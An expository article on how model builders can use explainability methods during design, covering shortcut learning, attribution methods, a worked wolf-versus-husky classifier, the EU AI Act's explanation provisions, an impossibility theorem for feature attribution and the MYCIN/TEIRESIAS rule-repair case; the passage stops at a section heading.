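# Using Explainability During the Design of AI Systems

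## Design choices, kinds of explanation and a small worked example

Explainability methods are techniques for finding out why a machine learning model produces the outputs it does. They can show which parts of an input a trained model relies on, what the model represents internally, or which training examples shaped it. Most people encounter them as end-user explanations, which explain a finished model's decision to someone who uses the model or is affected by it, such as an applicant whom a bank's model has turned down for a loan. The people who build a model can also use these methods at design time, the period before release when they can still change the training data, the architecture and the learning algorithm. They use the explanations to decide what to change in the next version. Most of the methods are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a model after it has been trained. Builders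 can still use them at design time because they usually train many versions before releasing one.

### Three design choices and a loop

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training uses examples to set them. The builder of a photograph classifier chooses which photographs to collect as training data and which label to attach to each. The architecture is the form of the function, including which inputs it takes and how its layers combine them. The learning algorithm is the procedure that sets the weights. It consists of a loss function, which measures how wrong the outputs are, any penalties the builder adds to the loss, and an optimiser that adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the total. Domingos, in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, divides a learner slightly differently, into representation, evaluation and optimisation.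 His "representation" is roughly the architecture, and he points out that choosing it means choosing the set of classifiers that training could produce.

Training data alone do not determine the function a model learns. Domingos gives the example of a yes-or-no function of 100 yes-or-no variables, where a million examples still leave 2^100 − 10^6 cases without a given answer. Something besides the examples has to determine the model's answers to the rest. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) attributes the model's choice of solution to architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation, which together make some solutions much easier to reach than others. These built-in preferences are usually called inductive bias.

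Builders rarely get these choices right the first time. Domingos describes the work as a loop of running the learner, analysing the results, modifying the data or the learner, and repeating. The standard tool for analysis is a test score, the share of correct outputs on examples held back from training. It measures how often the model is right, but not why. Explanations can supply some of that missing information, and in principle they can guide any of the three choices.

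*Beyond Explaining* (Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed methods that use explanations to change a model, and noted that people seldom used explanation tools for anything beyond visualisation. *IMPACTX* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2025) summarises where the surveyed methods intervene: the data, the intermediate features inside the network (which a method can scale or mask), the loss, and the gradient that drives each weight update. Loss and gradient both belong to the learning algorithm. Masking intermediate features is harder to classify, but it is closest to the architecture because it changes what passes through the network. Weber and colleagues also found that success depends on the model, the dataset and the explanation method, so none of the four is a safe default.

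### Shortcuts

When builders use explanations to find faults, they most often look for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not in the situations where people will use the model. Geirhos and colleagues describe a real classifier that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at that hospital.

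The researchers also demonstrated the mechanism with a toy example, a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, because it had learned to classify the pictures by location and not by shape.

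At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on more pictures of the same kind cannot show which rule the network learned, since all three give the right answer on every one. This situation is normal in machine learning because builders usually split one collection at random into a training set and a test set, so any accidental pattern in the collection turns up in both. The toy case also shows that data are not the only cause of shortcuts. The network in the example was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel position, and Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture, could not have taken the location shortcut.

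### Families of explanation methods

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that many explanation methods do the same thing to different objects: they assign scores to input features, training examples or internal components. They compute these scores by changing the object and observing the output, by taking gradients, or by fitting a simple linear model.

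Feature attribution gives each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a score for how much it contributed to the output. Scores drawn over an image make a heatmap. The simplest method is occlusion, which covers a patch of the image with a grey square and measures how much the output changes. Covering patches one at a time misses patches that matter only in combination, so methods based on the Shapley value, an idea from game theory, add each feature to every possible subset of the others and average the resulting changes. The number of subsets doubles with every extra feature, so the popular method SHAP approximates the average. Gradient methods instead compute how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. They need only one or a few passes through the network, whereas occlusion needs at least one per feature. LIME, also widely used, fits a linear model to the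 network's behaviour around a single input and uses its coefficients as the scores. Different methods can disagree about the same prediction. Zhang and colleagues connect this to earlier work showing that eight prominent methods are all local approximations of the model that differ in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the fit.

Training-data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour would change if the builder removed or reweighted given training examples. Leave-one-out measures this directly by retraining without one example, comparing the two models, and repeating this for each example. This takes too much computation for large datasets, so most methods approximate it. Influence functions estimate the effect of a removal from the first and second derivatives of the loss, without retraining, but they make assumptions about the shape of the loss that deep networks generally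 don't meet. TracIn follows the training run and adds up, step by step, how closely the update from a training example matches the update that would help on the test input. Datamodels use more computation. They train many models on different subsets of the data, then fit a linear model that predicts the output from which examples were present. One common use of training-data attribution is finding mislabelled examples.

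Pixels and single training examples are often too small a unit for a person to reason with, so concept methods describe a model in terms such as "striped" or "has wheels". To check for a concept, a researcher gives the network examples with and without it and records the activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally while processing each input. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart from their activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept, but the network may not use that information to reach its output. The worked example below includes a case where it does not. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) distinguishes work on making models easier to interpret from work on making them generalise better, and puts most of the existing literature in the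 first group.

Training a probe requires someone to think of a concept first, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds directions in a network's activations that people then try to label by looking at what switches each one on. It is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Its encoder turns the activations into a long list of non-negative numbers, one per direction, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from the list. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the numbers, so most of them end up at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active on any token (a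 word or piece of a word), and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One direction responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and also to pictures of it, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. The method left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and in the largest autoencoder about 65% of the directions never switched on in a sample of ten million tokens. The researchers also caution against inferring much from the existence of a direction, since a model can represent lying without lying.

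A circuit is a small set of connected parts inside a network that carries out one task. Researchers look for circuits by intervening on the network. They may record every activation on an ordinary input, run the network again on a corrupted input that changes the output, then restore the recorded activations one component at a time to see which component brings back the original output. They may also use ablation, which means removing or neutralising a part to see what changes. Ablation gives direct evidence of what the network uses, which a probe does not.

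### A classifier that reads the snow

Suppose a builder wants a classifier for photographs of wolves (label y = +1) and huskies (y = −1). To keep the arithmetic small, let each photograph arrive as two numbers. The animal's shape, x1, is +1 for a wolf's shape and −1 for a husky's. The background, x2, is +1 for snow and −1 for no snow. The classifier computes a score, w1·x1 + w2·x2, and answers "wolf" if the score is positive and "husky" if it is negative. By accident, every wolf in the training photographs stands in snow and no husky does, so x1 = x2 = y throughout. (The animals come from a well-known experiment in which researchers planted just such a fault on purpose.)

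With squared error as the loss, every training photograph contributes (w1 + w2 − 1)². Any pair of weights that sums to 1 therefore fits the data perfectly, and the learning algorithm determines which pair results. When gradient descent, the standard optimiser, starts at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, both weights rise to 0.2, then 0.32, then 0.392, and on towards 0.5, because the slope is the same for each. Of all the solutions, (0.5, 0.5) has the smallest sum of squared weights. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, explains why gradient descent from zero ends at this smallest-weight solution in problems with more weights than examples, and the same reasoning holds here. A different starting point can lead to a different solution. Because both weights always change by the same amount, a run that starts at (0.6, 0) ends at (0.8, 0.2).

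The choice is just as arbitrary when the weights are penalised. *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) explains that ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, gives each of k identical inputs 1/k of the weight that one of them would get alone. The lasso, which penalises absolute values, tends to give weight to only one of several closely correlated inputs. If shape and snow agreed on nearly every photograph instead of all of them, a builder using the lasso might get either a shape classifier or a snow classifier.

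| Weights (shape, snow) | Score, wolf in snow | Score, wolf on bare ground | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The test photographs, held back from the same collection, all show either a wolf in snow or a husky without snow. All three classifiers label every one correctly, so a builder who looked only at the test score would see 100% and might well release the model. But for a photograph of a wolf on bare ground, shape contributes +0.5 and snow contributes −0.5, so the score is 0, which favours neither label.

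A feature attribution can reveal the problem without that photograph. An ordinary wolf in snow has a score of 1. Setting the snow input to 0, the neutral value, lowers the score to 0.5, so half of it came from snow. Gradient methods and Shapley values give the same split, because in a linear model with a neutral point at zero, each input's contribution is its weight times its value. In a deep network, they could easily differ. Explanations are useful at design time because they can reveal a fault that nobody suspects yet. A test with conflicting photographs would also have exposed this fault, but somebody would have had to suspect the snow before collecting them.

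Some kinds of explanation would not have helped. Leave-one-out gives every training photograph a score of zero here, because the remaining photographs still lead to (0.5, 0.5). The problem is a kind of photograph missing from the collection, not any single photograph in it. A probe could mislead. The classifier with weights (1, 0) ignores snow completely, but a probe trained to predict the presence of snow from its scores on the original photographs would be right every time, because shape perfectly predicts snow in those photographs.

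Having seen the attribution, the builder can repair the classifier through any of the three design choices.

Designers can change the data by adding photographs in which snow and label disagree, such as a wolf on bare ground. Fitting the original photographs exactly requires w1 + w2 = 1, fitting the new ones requires w1 − w2 = 1, and only the weights (1, 0) satisfy both. A single such photograph is enough if training runs until the fit is perfect. With a penalty on the weights, the proportion of these photographs matters. Suppose the loss is the average squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of squared weights. If 1% of the photographs show a disagreement, the solution is about (0.56, 0.39), and snow keeps most of its influence. If half of them do, the solution is about (0.91, 0).

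**Learning algorithm.** The designer can keep the photographs and penalise the output's sensitivity to snow. The derivative of the score with respect to x2 is w2, so the loss becomes (w1 + w2 − 1)² + μ·w2², where μ is any positive number. Both terms are zero only when (w1, w2) = (1, 0). In a linear model, this is a ridge penalty on one weight. The software that Friedman and colleagues published lets users set a separate penalty for each input. For deep networks, where no single weight represents snow, researchers have published penalties on the gradient itself.

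Deleting x2 as an input changes the architecture. The score is then w1·x1, fitting the data requires w1 = 1, and the model is equivalent to one with weights (1, 0).

The attribution provides no basis for choosing one of these repairs over the others, or even for treating snow as the problem. Shape and snow are interchangeable in the training data and each gets half of the score, so a builder who wanted a snow detector would read the same numbers as evidence that the classifier relies too heavily on the animal's shape. The builder decides that shape is the intended feature, based on their own knowledge of what a wolf is.

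The choice of repair matters because the repairs are equivalent only in an example this simple. New photographs cost money, and wolves on bare ground may be hard to find. A penalty requires someone to mark where the snow is. Deleting an input looks easiest, but it works only if no other input carries the unwanted information. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the names of all-women colleges.

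Deleting an input can do harm even when it really removes the information. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this with a small example. The target is 2·z1 + 2·z2, where z1 and z2 are the legitimate features, and the spurious feature is s = z1 + α·z2, which adds no information of its own. The only training example has z1 = 1 and z2 = 0, so s = 1 and the target is 2. Without s, the smallest-weight solution is (2, 0), which ignores z2. With s, the smallest-weight solution puts 1 on z1 and 1 on s, which is equivalent to weights of 2 and α on the legitimate features. If α is 2, the model with s is exactly right, and deleting s makes it wrong whenever z2 is not zero. Deletion raises the error for any α between 0 and 4 and lowers it outside that range. Khani and Liang also prove that the outcome depends on how the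 legitimate features are distributed in training and in use, so a builder cannot predict it from the spurious feature and the label alone.

Deleting one shortcut can also strengthen another. Suppose the wolf classifier has a third input, an overcast sky, that also matches the label in every training photograph. The smallest-weight solution then gives each input a weight of one third. Deleting snow raises the weights on shape and sky to one half each, so the classifier depends more on the sky. Khani and Liang found the same effect in a network trained on photographs of celebrities to predict whether the person was wearing lipstick. Removing hair colour as a spurious feature made the network less robust to whether the person wore earrings.

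## What counts as an explanation at design time, in definition and theory

The wolf classifier came from a set of photographs, a formula with two inputs, and gradient descent starting at zero. More generally, a trained model is f = T(D, H, L), where D is the training data, H the architecture, L the learning algorithm (including its penalties and starting weights) and T the process of training. Before release, the builder can change D, H or L, whereas an applicant whom the bank's model turns down deals only with f.

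An end-user explanation holds f fixed and accounts for the output f(x) on a particular input x. It may describe what would happen if the input were different, for example that the same model would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been higher. A design-time explanation has to support a prediction about a different model, such as how T(D′, H, L) would differ from T(D, H, L) if the builder replaced D with D′, or the equivalent for a change to H or L. Information about a model counts as a design-time explanation to the extent that it lets the builder predict such differences better than they could without it. Most deep networks start from random weights, so the prediction is about what usually happens over several training runs.

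A feature attribution alone does not meet this definition. Suppose two builders have the same wolf and husky photographs. One trains without a penalty and gets the weights (0.5, 0.5), while the other adds a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squared weights and gets about (0.48, 0.48). Both builders find through feature attribution that half of the score comes from snow. Both then add photographs until 1% of the collection shows an animal against the "wrong" background. Without the penalty, snow loses all its influence once training reaches a perfect fit, but with the penalty it keeps most of its influence. The builders could not have predicted this difference from the attribution alone, because it describes f and contains nothing about L. To use the attribution at design time, a builder also needs to know how training will respond to a change in the data.

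Ablation has a similar limitation. In the version of the classifier with an overcast sky as a third input, neutralising snow in the trained model leaves the weights on shape and sky at one third each, whereas retraining without snow raises each to one half. The ablation correctly shows how the existing model behaves without snow, but anyone who used it to predict how the retrained model behaves would underestimate how much that model depends on the sky.

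Training-data attribution comes closest to the definition because it estimates a difference between two trained models. But it only covers changes to D, and usually only removing or reweighting examples the builder already has.

### Explanations for builders and for users

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, make a related distinction, dividing research on explainable AI (XAI) into two cultures by who the explanations are for. BLUE XAI produces explanations for people who use a model or receive its decisions, such as a bank's customers or a hospital's patients. RED XAI produces them for the people who train, audit, debug and improve models. RED stands for "Research on data, Explore models, Debug models", and the letters of BLUE come from "responsiBle models, Legal issues, trUst in predictions, Ethical issues". The names also allude to computer security, where a red team attacks a system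 to find its weaknesses and a blue team defends it.

| | End-user explanation (BLUE) | Design-time explanation (part of RED) |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Customer, patient or other lay user | Model developer or researcher |
| Timing | Mostly while the model is in use | Mostly during training |
| Purpose | Accept or challenge a decision | Find faults and decide what to change |
| Tolerable complexity | Low, because many readers have no technical background | High, as long as the explanation is faithful to the model |
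| Test of success | The reader understands the decision and can act on it | The predicted change appears when the builder retrains |

The first four rows mostly follow Biecek and Samek. The last row follows from the definitions above, though it fits their view that an explanation method is good if it brings a measurable benefit. That benefit may be quite different for a lay user, a radiologist and a developer. A builder can measure it fairly easily, at least in principle, by retraining with the change the explanation suggested and comparing the result with a model that someone changed without seeing the explanation.

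RED XAI is broader than design-time use. It also includes auditing a finished model that the auditor cannot change, and explaining a well-performing model to learn about the world. As an example of the scientific use, Biecek and Samek cite a study that used explanations of a deep learning model to discover a structural class of antibiotics. The researchers used the model to study chemistry and did not need to predict how retraining would change it.

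Biecek and Samek trace some of the field's confusion to five beliefs they consider fallacies. One is that models divide neatly into interpretable ones and black boxes. They argue that a model with as few as ten parameters is difficult to analyse, and that calling linear models and decision trees "transparent" creates the illusion that they are correct and free of bias. The wolf classifier is evidence for the second point, because anyone can read its two weights and it still confuses wolves with snow.

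Biecek and Samek argue that explanation methods measure different things and that a builder should combine several. It is another fallacy to think that there is one best method, which researchers only have to find. Papers that introduce a method often start with a list of desirable properties and then present a method that has them. The SHAP and LIME papers both did this, with different lists.

The belief in "true explanations" matters most for builders. In medical imaging, researchers often grade an explanation method by how well its heatmaps overlap with the area an expert marked as the tumour. Poor overlap may mean that the method is bad, or that the method is fine and the model is using the wrong part of the image. Builders are trying to find the second case. Grading methods by their agreement with experts would favour a method that draws plausible heatmaps for a faulty model over one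 that reveals the fault.

The remaining two fallacies are treating a user study as the ultimate validation of a method, as reviewers often do, and assuming that explanations exist to increase users' trust, as many papers do. Biecek and Samek point out that end users never see the explanations a developer uses during development, so they don't need to evaluate them. They also complain that expecting user studies makes it hard to publish advanced methods meant only for developers. They are right about end users, but developers can misread a heatmap as easily as anyone, so studies of developers are still needed to find out whether a method helps them.

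Biecek and Samek argue that RED XAI gets too little attention, based on their reading of highly cited recent reviews, most of which focus on trust, fairness and non-technical audiences. They count the survey by Weber and colleagues among the few exceptions. This is informal evidence about what academics write, and it may understate what companies do because, as Biecek and Samek mention, a firm with a good debugging method may keep it secret as a competitive advantage.

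One of their proposals is to explain a whole Rashomon set, a group of models that perform about equally well but reach their answers differently. (The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film, in which four witnesses tell different stories of the same murder.) The wolf classifiers with the same perfect test score form such a set, so a builder needs another criterion for choosing among them, and a good one is whether the model relies on snow. This proposal has no counterpart for users, because they see only the decision of the model the builder picked.

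Dividing explanations by reader is useful even when developers and end users look at the same heatmap, because they need different things from it. Biecek and Samek suggest the name "Purple XAI" for methods that both groups share, with SHAP as the main example. The pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals by a metal token on the X-ray shows the difference. A heatmap that highlights the token gives a doctor enough reason to distrust that diagnosis. The builder has to find out how many scans contain a token, whether tokens correlate with pneumonia in the training data, and what the model would rely on without them, none of which can be learned from one heatmap. A version simplified for patients might also leave out the small contribution from the corner of the image that would have alerted the builder.

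A harder objection to answer is that people affected by a system may notice faults its builders miss. A loan applicant may know that an address in her credit report belongs to someone else, or that the "gap" in her employment was parental leave. The builder could not learn this by analysing the training data. But she sees only her own case, and it is hard to tell from one case whether the model is faulty or a database entry is wrong. Her complaint also comes after release, unless the builder has invited people like her to try earlier versions. An explanation written for her can therefore contribute to the design of the next version if her complaint reaches the builder and the builder checks whether other cases show the same fault. The division between RED and BLUE describes typical uses and should not be a reason to keep users' explanations from developers.

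### Explainability-by-Design

Using explanations to design a model is different from designing a system that can explain itself, though people easily confuse the two. A team can use heatmaps throughout development and then release a model that offers its users no explanations. Another team can build a system that explains every decision in clear prose without having used explanations to improve the underlying model.

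*A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for the second team. The idea comes from Privacy by Design, the principle that engineers should build privacy protection into a system from the start. More and more laws call for organisations to explain automated decisions, but there are few technical methods for doing so, and Huynh and colleagues want to avoid explanations that engineers add only after building the system.

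Huynh and colleagues' method has three phases. Domain experts, who may be lawyers, managers, policymakers or sociologists, first list the explanations that the law or the business requires. Data engineers then make the application log its activity as provenance, a graph that records which data, people and organisations contributed to a decision. They also write plans for turning queries of this graph into sentences. Finally, the stakeholders check whether the resulting explanations meet the requirements. Huynh and colleagues tried the engineering phase on two scenarios, refused credit cards and the allocation of school places, which they developed with a credit rating agency and a local education authority. Development took as little as two hours per sentence. They decided against using generative AI to write the sentences because it can produce false statements, which an organisation with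 a legal duty to explain can't risk.

The method is designed to explain more than the machine learning model. Huynh and colleagues argue that a feature attribution may be useful to a data engineer but is unlikely to help a layperson understand a decision, since the model is often one part of a longer process. In the credit card scenario, a bank rejects an applicant after getting a report from a credit agency, and a useful explanation has to cover both the report and the bank's rules.

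As a result, a system can satisfy the whole methodology and still contain a model that relies on a shortcut. A wolf-spotting service built this way could accurately report which photograph it received, who sent it and which version of the classifier labelled it a wolf, even if the classifier based that label on the snow. The methodology does overlap slightly with design-time use. Huynh and colleagues define an explanation as a statement that helps its recipient understand a decision and, where necessary, take action, and their examples of action include correcting the decision-making process. Provenance that traces a series of bad decisions to one data source would help a builder make that correction.

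Explainability-by-Design also differs from explainable-by-design models, despite the similar name. Designers constrain the architecture or training of these models so that people can read their workings directly. For instance, a concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named and then computes its output from them. Choosing such a model changes H, whereas Explainability-by-Design leaves D, H and L as they are and adds software around f.

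Explaining a model after release often involves the same computation as explaining it during development. A bank may run SHAP on its finished model when a customer asks about a refusal, and a developer may have run it on the same model a month earlier. The developer's run is a design-time use because its result can still affect the model that the bank releases, while the customer's explanation can only affect a later version.

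### Two articles of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates how companies design certain systems to be understandable and how organisations explain individual decisions, but neither provision requires design-time explanations as defined above.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for deployers to understand the outputs and use them appropriately, and to supply clear instructions, according to the *Article 13* page of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a bank that has bought a credit-scoring product. The builder must therefore meet this duty during design, but the explanation is for its customer. Explanation methods can help. The appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, *Transparency and Provision of Information*,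 lists them as contributing to transparent operation and as a direct source of the information deployers need to explain outputs.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain AI-based decisions a right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, it covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system in certain listed areas. A person can demand an explanation if such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider its impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. These sound closer to the provenance-based letters of Huynh and colleagues than to a heatmap. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European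 consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanations must also enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc is more sceptical and suggests that Article 86 may have limited practical impact alongside the similar right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

The two articles now apply from different dates. Most of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the part that contains Article 13. That part will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and access to essential services. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of their role in products such as those in Annex I. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant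 date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The amendment did not change Article 86, so it still applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the rules for classifying systems as high-risk among those postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. It is unclear what a rejected applicant can demand in the meantime.

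The Act comes closer to design-time use in its rules on bias, which oblige providers of high-risk systems to detect, prevent and correct biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination. The amended Act also allows providers to process sensitive personal data for this purpose when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. A builder may need this permission to check whether a hiring model uses a substitute for ethnicity, because that is hard to do without data on ethnicity itself. Builders can choose whether to use explanation methods or compare error rates between groups.

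### The impossibility theorem

A builder who works from a feature attribution first has to use the scores to infer something about how the current model behaves, for example that its output would change if the snow were gone. The builder then has to infer from this behaviour what a retrained model would do. The example of the two penalties showed how the second inference can fail. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that for some of the most popular methods, the first can fail too.

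Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on a baseline, which is a set of comparison inputs (or a single one, such as an all-black image). A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. People often cite these properties as reasons to trust the two methods.

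The task is to find out how the output responds when one feature changes by up to δ and everything else stays the same. Bilodeau and colleagues call this counterfactual model behaviour. People commonly use attributions to answer two questions of this kind. In recourse, the user wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the result. When looking for spurious features, the builder wants to know whether the output responds to a feature at all.

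The problem appears even in a model with a single feature. Suppose a bank scores applicants by income alone, scaled so that this applicant's income is 0 and the baseline income is −1. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 0 minus the score at −1. Here are four possible models, each made of straight line segments between the points shown.

| Model | Score at −1 (baseline) | Score at −0.2 | Score at 0 (applicant) | Score at 0.2 | Attribution of income |
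|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

A slightly higher income helps the applicant under model A, hurts under model B and makes no difference under model C, but income's attribution is 1 in all three cases. Model D behaves exactly like model A near the applicant, but its attribution for income is 0. The attribution depends on the baseline, which lies outside the region the applicant cares about, and a flexible model's outputs can take any values there without affecting its behaviour near the applicant. Linearity extends the example to models with many features, since income must receive the same attribution in a larger model whose output depends only on income.

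The general theorem needs two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the input, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range of interest. When the baseline is the training data, one training example outside the range is enough. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, because their slope near the applicant is the same as their slope everywhere else. This is why the attribution for the wolf classifier could be trusted.

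Under these conditions, take any two local behaviours that a user might want to tell apart, such as rising and falling, and any rule for deciding between them from the attribution. Let the specificity be the probability that the rule correctly accepts the first behaviour, and the sensitivity the probability that it correctly detects the second, both for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

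specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip, which achieves 0.5 for both, already reaches the limit, and so does always giving the same answer, which achieves 1 and 0. No way of interpreting the scores can do better, because for any attribution value and any local behaviour, some model in the class has both.

This undermines some common ways of reading attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. Model D shows why this inference does not hold in general.

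The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, which training may rarely produce, so it does not rule out that real networks are better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with a result about averages and with experiments. For the average, they consider functions of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, with a suitable baseline, the sign of any complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. This family of functions is far too simple for the main theorem to apply.

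They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They computed attributions for 20 test examples per network, then found the correct answers by moving a feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recording the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case, for both recourse and spurious features. Simple gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but there was no way to predict when. On images, every method was near random guessing.

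The image results are weaker evidence about design than they look, because each "feature" was a single pixel, and slightly changing one pixel hardly affects most image classifiers. Builders usually read heatmaps by region, such as the snow in a photograph, which covers thousands of pixels. The theorem also applies to groups of features, so there is no general guarantee for heatmap regions either, but the experiments don't show how often readings of whole regions fail in practice.

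Gradients are reliable if the change of interest is small enough, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear methods can fail even then. For larger changes, they recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. They prove that this works for detecting spurious features, provided that there is a limit L on how fast the output can change. If the user wants to detect an output change of size ε when one feature moves by up to δ, testing n random values gives a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. Limiting how fast the output can change does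 not make SHAP or Integrated Gradients reliable, since the theorem still holds for such models.

Builders are well placed to test an explanation by experiment. They have access to the model before release and can run it as often as their resources allow, while a rejected applicant usually gets one decision and perhaps one explanation. If SHAP highlights the snow in photos of wolves, the builder can paste the same wolves onto grass and count how many labels change. The attribution is useful because it suggests what to test, even though it can't establish on its own that the model relies on the snow.

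An attribution near zero deserves more suspicion than a high one. A builder who sees a high score for snow will probably investigate, and loses only some time if it was a false alarm, but after a low score the builder may conclude that the model doesn't use snow and release the model. For a feature that would do harm as a shortcut, such as a hospital's token on an X-ray, it makes sense to run the test with altered inputs whatever the attribution is.

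The theorem does not cover probes, circuits or training-data attribution, and it has no bearing on what happens when a builder retrains the model. Even a perfect answer about the current model does not settle how the retrained one will behave. A builder who pastes wolves onto grass and confirms that the classifier relies on the snow still has to choose between new photographs, a penalty and a different set of inputs. The only direct way to check that choice is to train the new model and repeat the test.

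## Case reports of faults in training data and rules found through explanations

An early record of explanations guiding a repair comes from MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford wrote in the 1970s to advise doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. Its medical knowledge consisted of several hundred hand-written if-then rules, each with a number for the strength of its conclusion. Changing a rule and repeating a test takes minutes, whereas retraining a network and testing it again can take days. MYCIN's builders wanted explanations partly for their own use. According to the team's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the first explanation feature was a debugging command that displayed the current rule in programming code. The team translated the rules into English after realising that doctors might want to see them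 too.

### A missing rule in MYCIN

*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that let a medical expert correct MYCIN's rules without a programmer. In a session from December 1975, MYCIN named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as the likely causes of a patient's blood infection. The expert said that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that two other bacteria were missing.

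TEIRESIAS printed the rule that had produced *Pseudomonas*. The rule gave weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas* if the organism had a certain shape, staining and use of oxygen, and its category was unknown. The expert objected to the last condition because MYCIN should have concluded that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of mostly gut bacteria. TEIRESIAS then showed the two rules that could have led to this conclusion and the condition on which each had failed. One, for example, applied only to infections caught in hospital. The expert accepted both rules as correct, so a rule had to be missing.

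He typed in a new rule, which gave strong evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae when the patient had a primary blood infection and the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body. TEIRESIAS compared it with existing rules on the same subject and proposed a third condition, that the organism had entered through the gut, because similar rules usually included the point of entry. It then ran MYCIN again on the same patient, and all three errors were gone. With the category known, the *Pseudomonas* rule no longer applied, and another rule that needed the category added the two missing bacteria.

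This fits the definition of a design-time explanation unusually well. The explanation was a record of the actual computation, and no training came between the change and its result, so the expert could largely predict what a new rule would do. Davis also thought the explanation made the expert's job easier, because saying what would have prevented one particular mistake is much easier than saying in general what a program should know.

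But the session was a demonstration in which Davis played the expert himself. He had created the fault by deleting a rule, chosen because it would show many of the program's features. The rerun covered one patient. He acknowledged that working out how a new rule affects all the others was still difficult, and that adding one rule at a time suits the late stages of development, when only a few rules are missing.

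### Asthma and the choice of a pneumonia model

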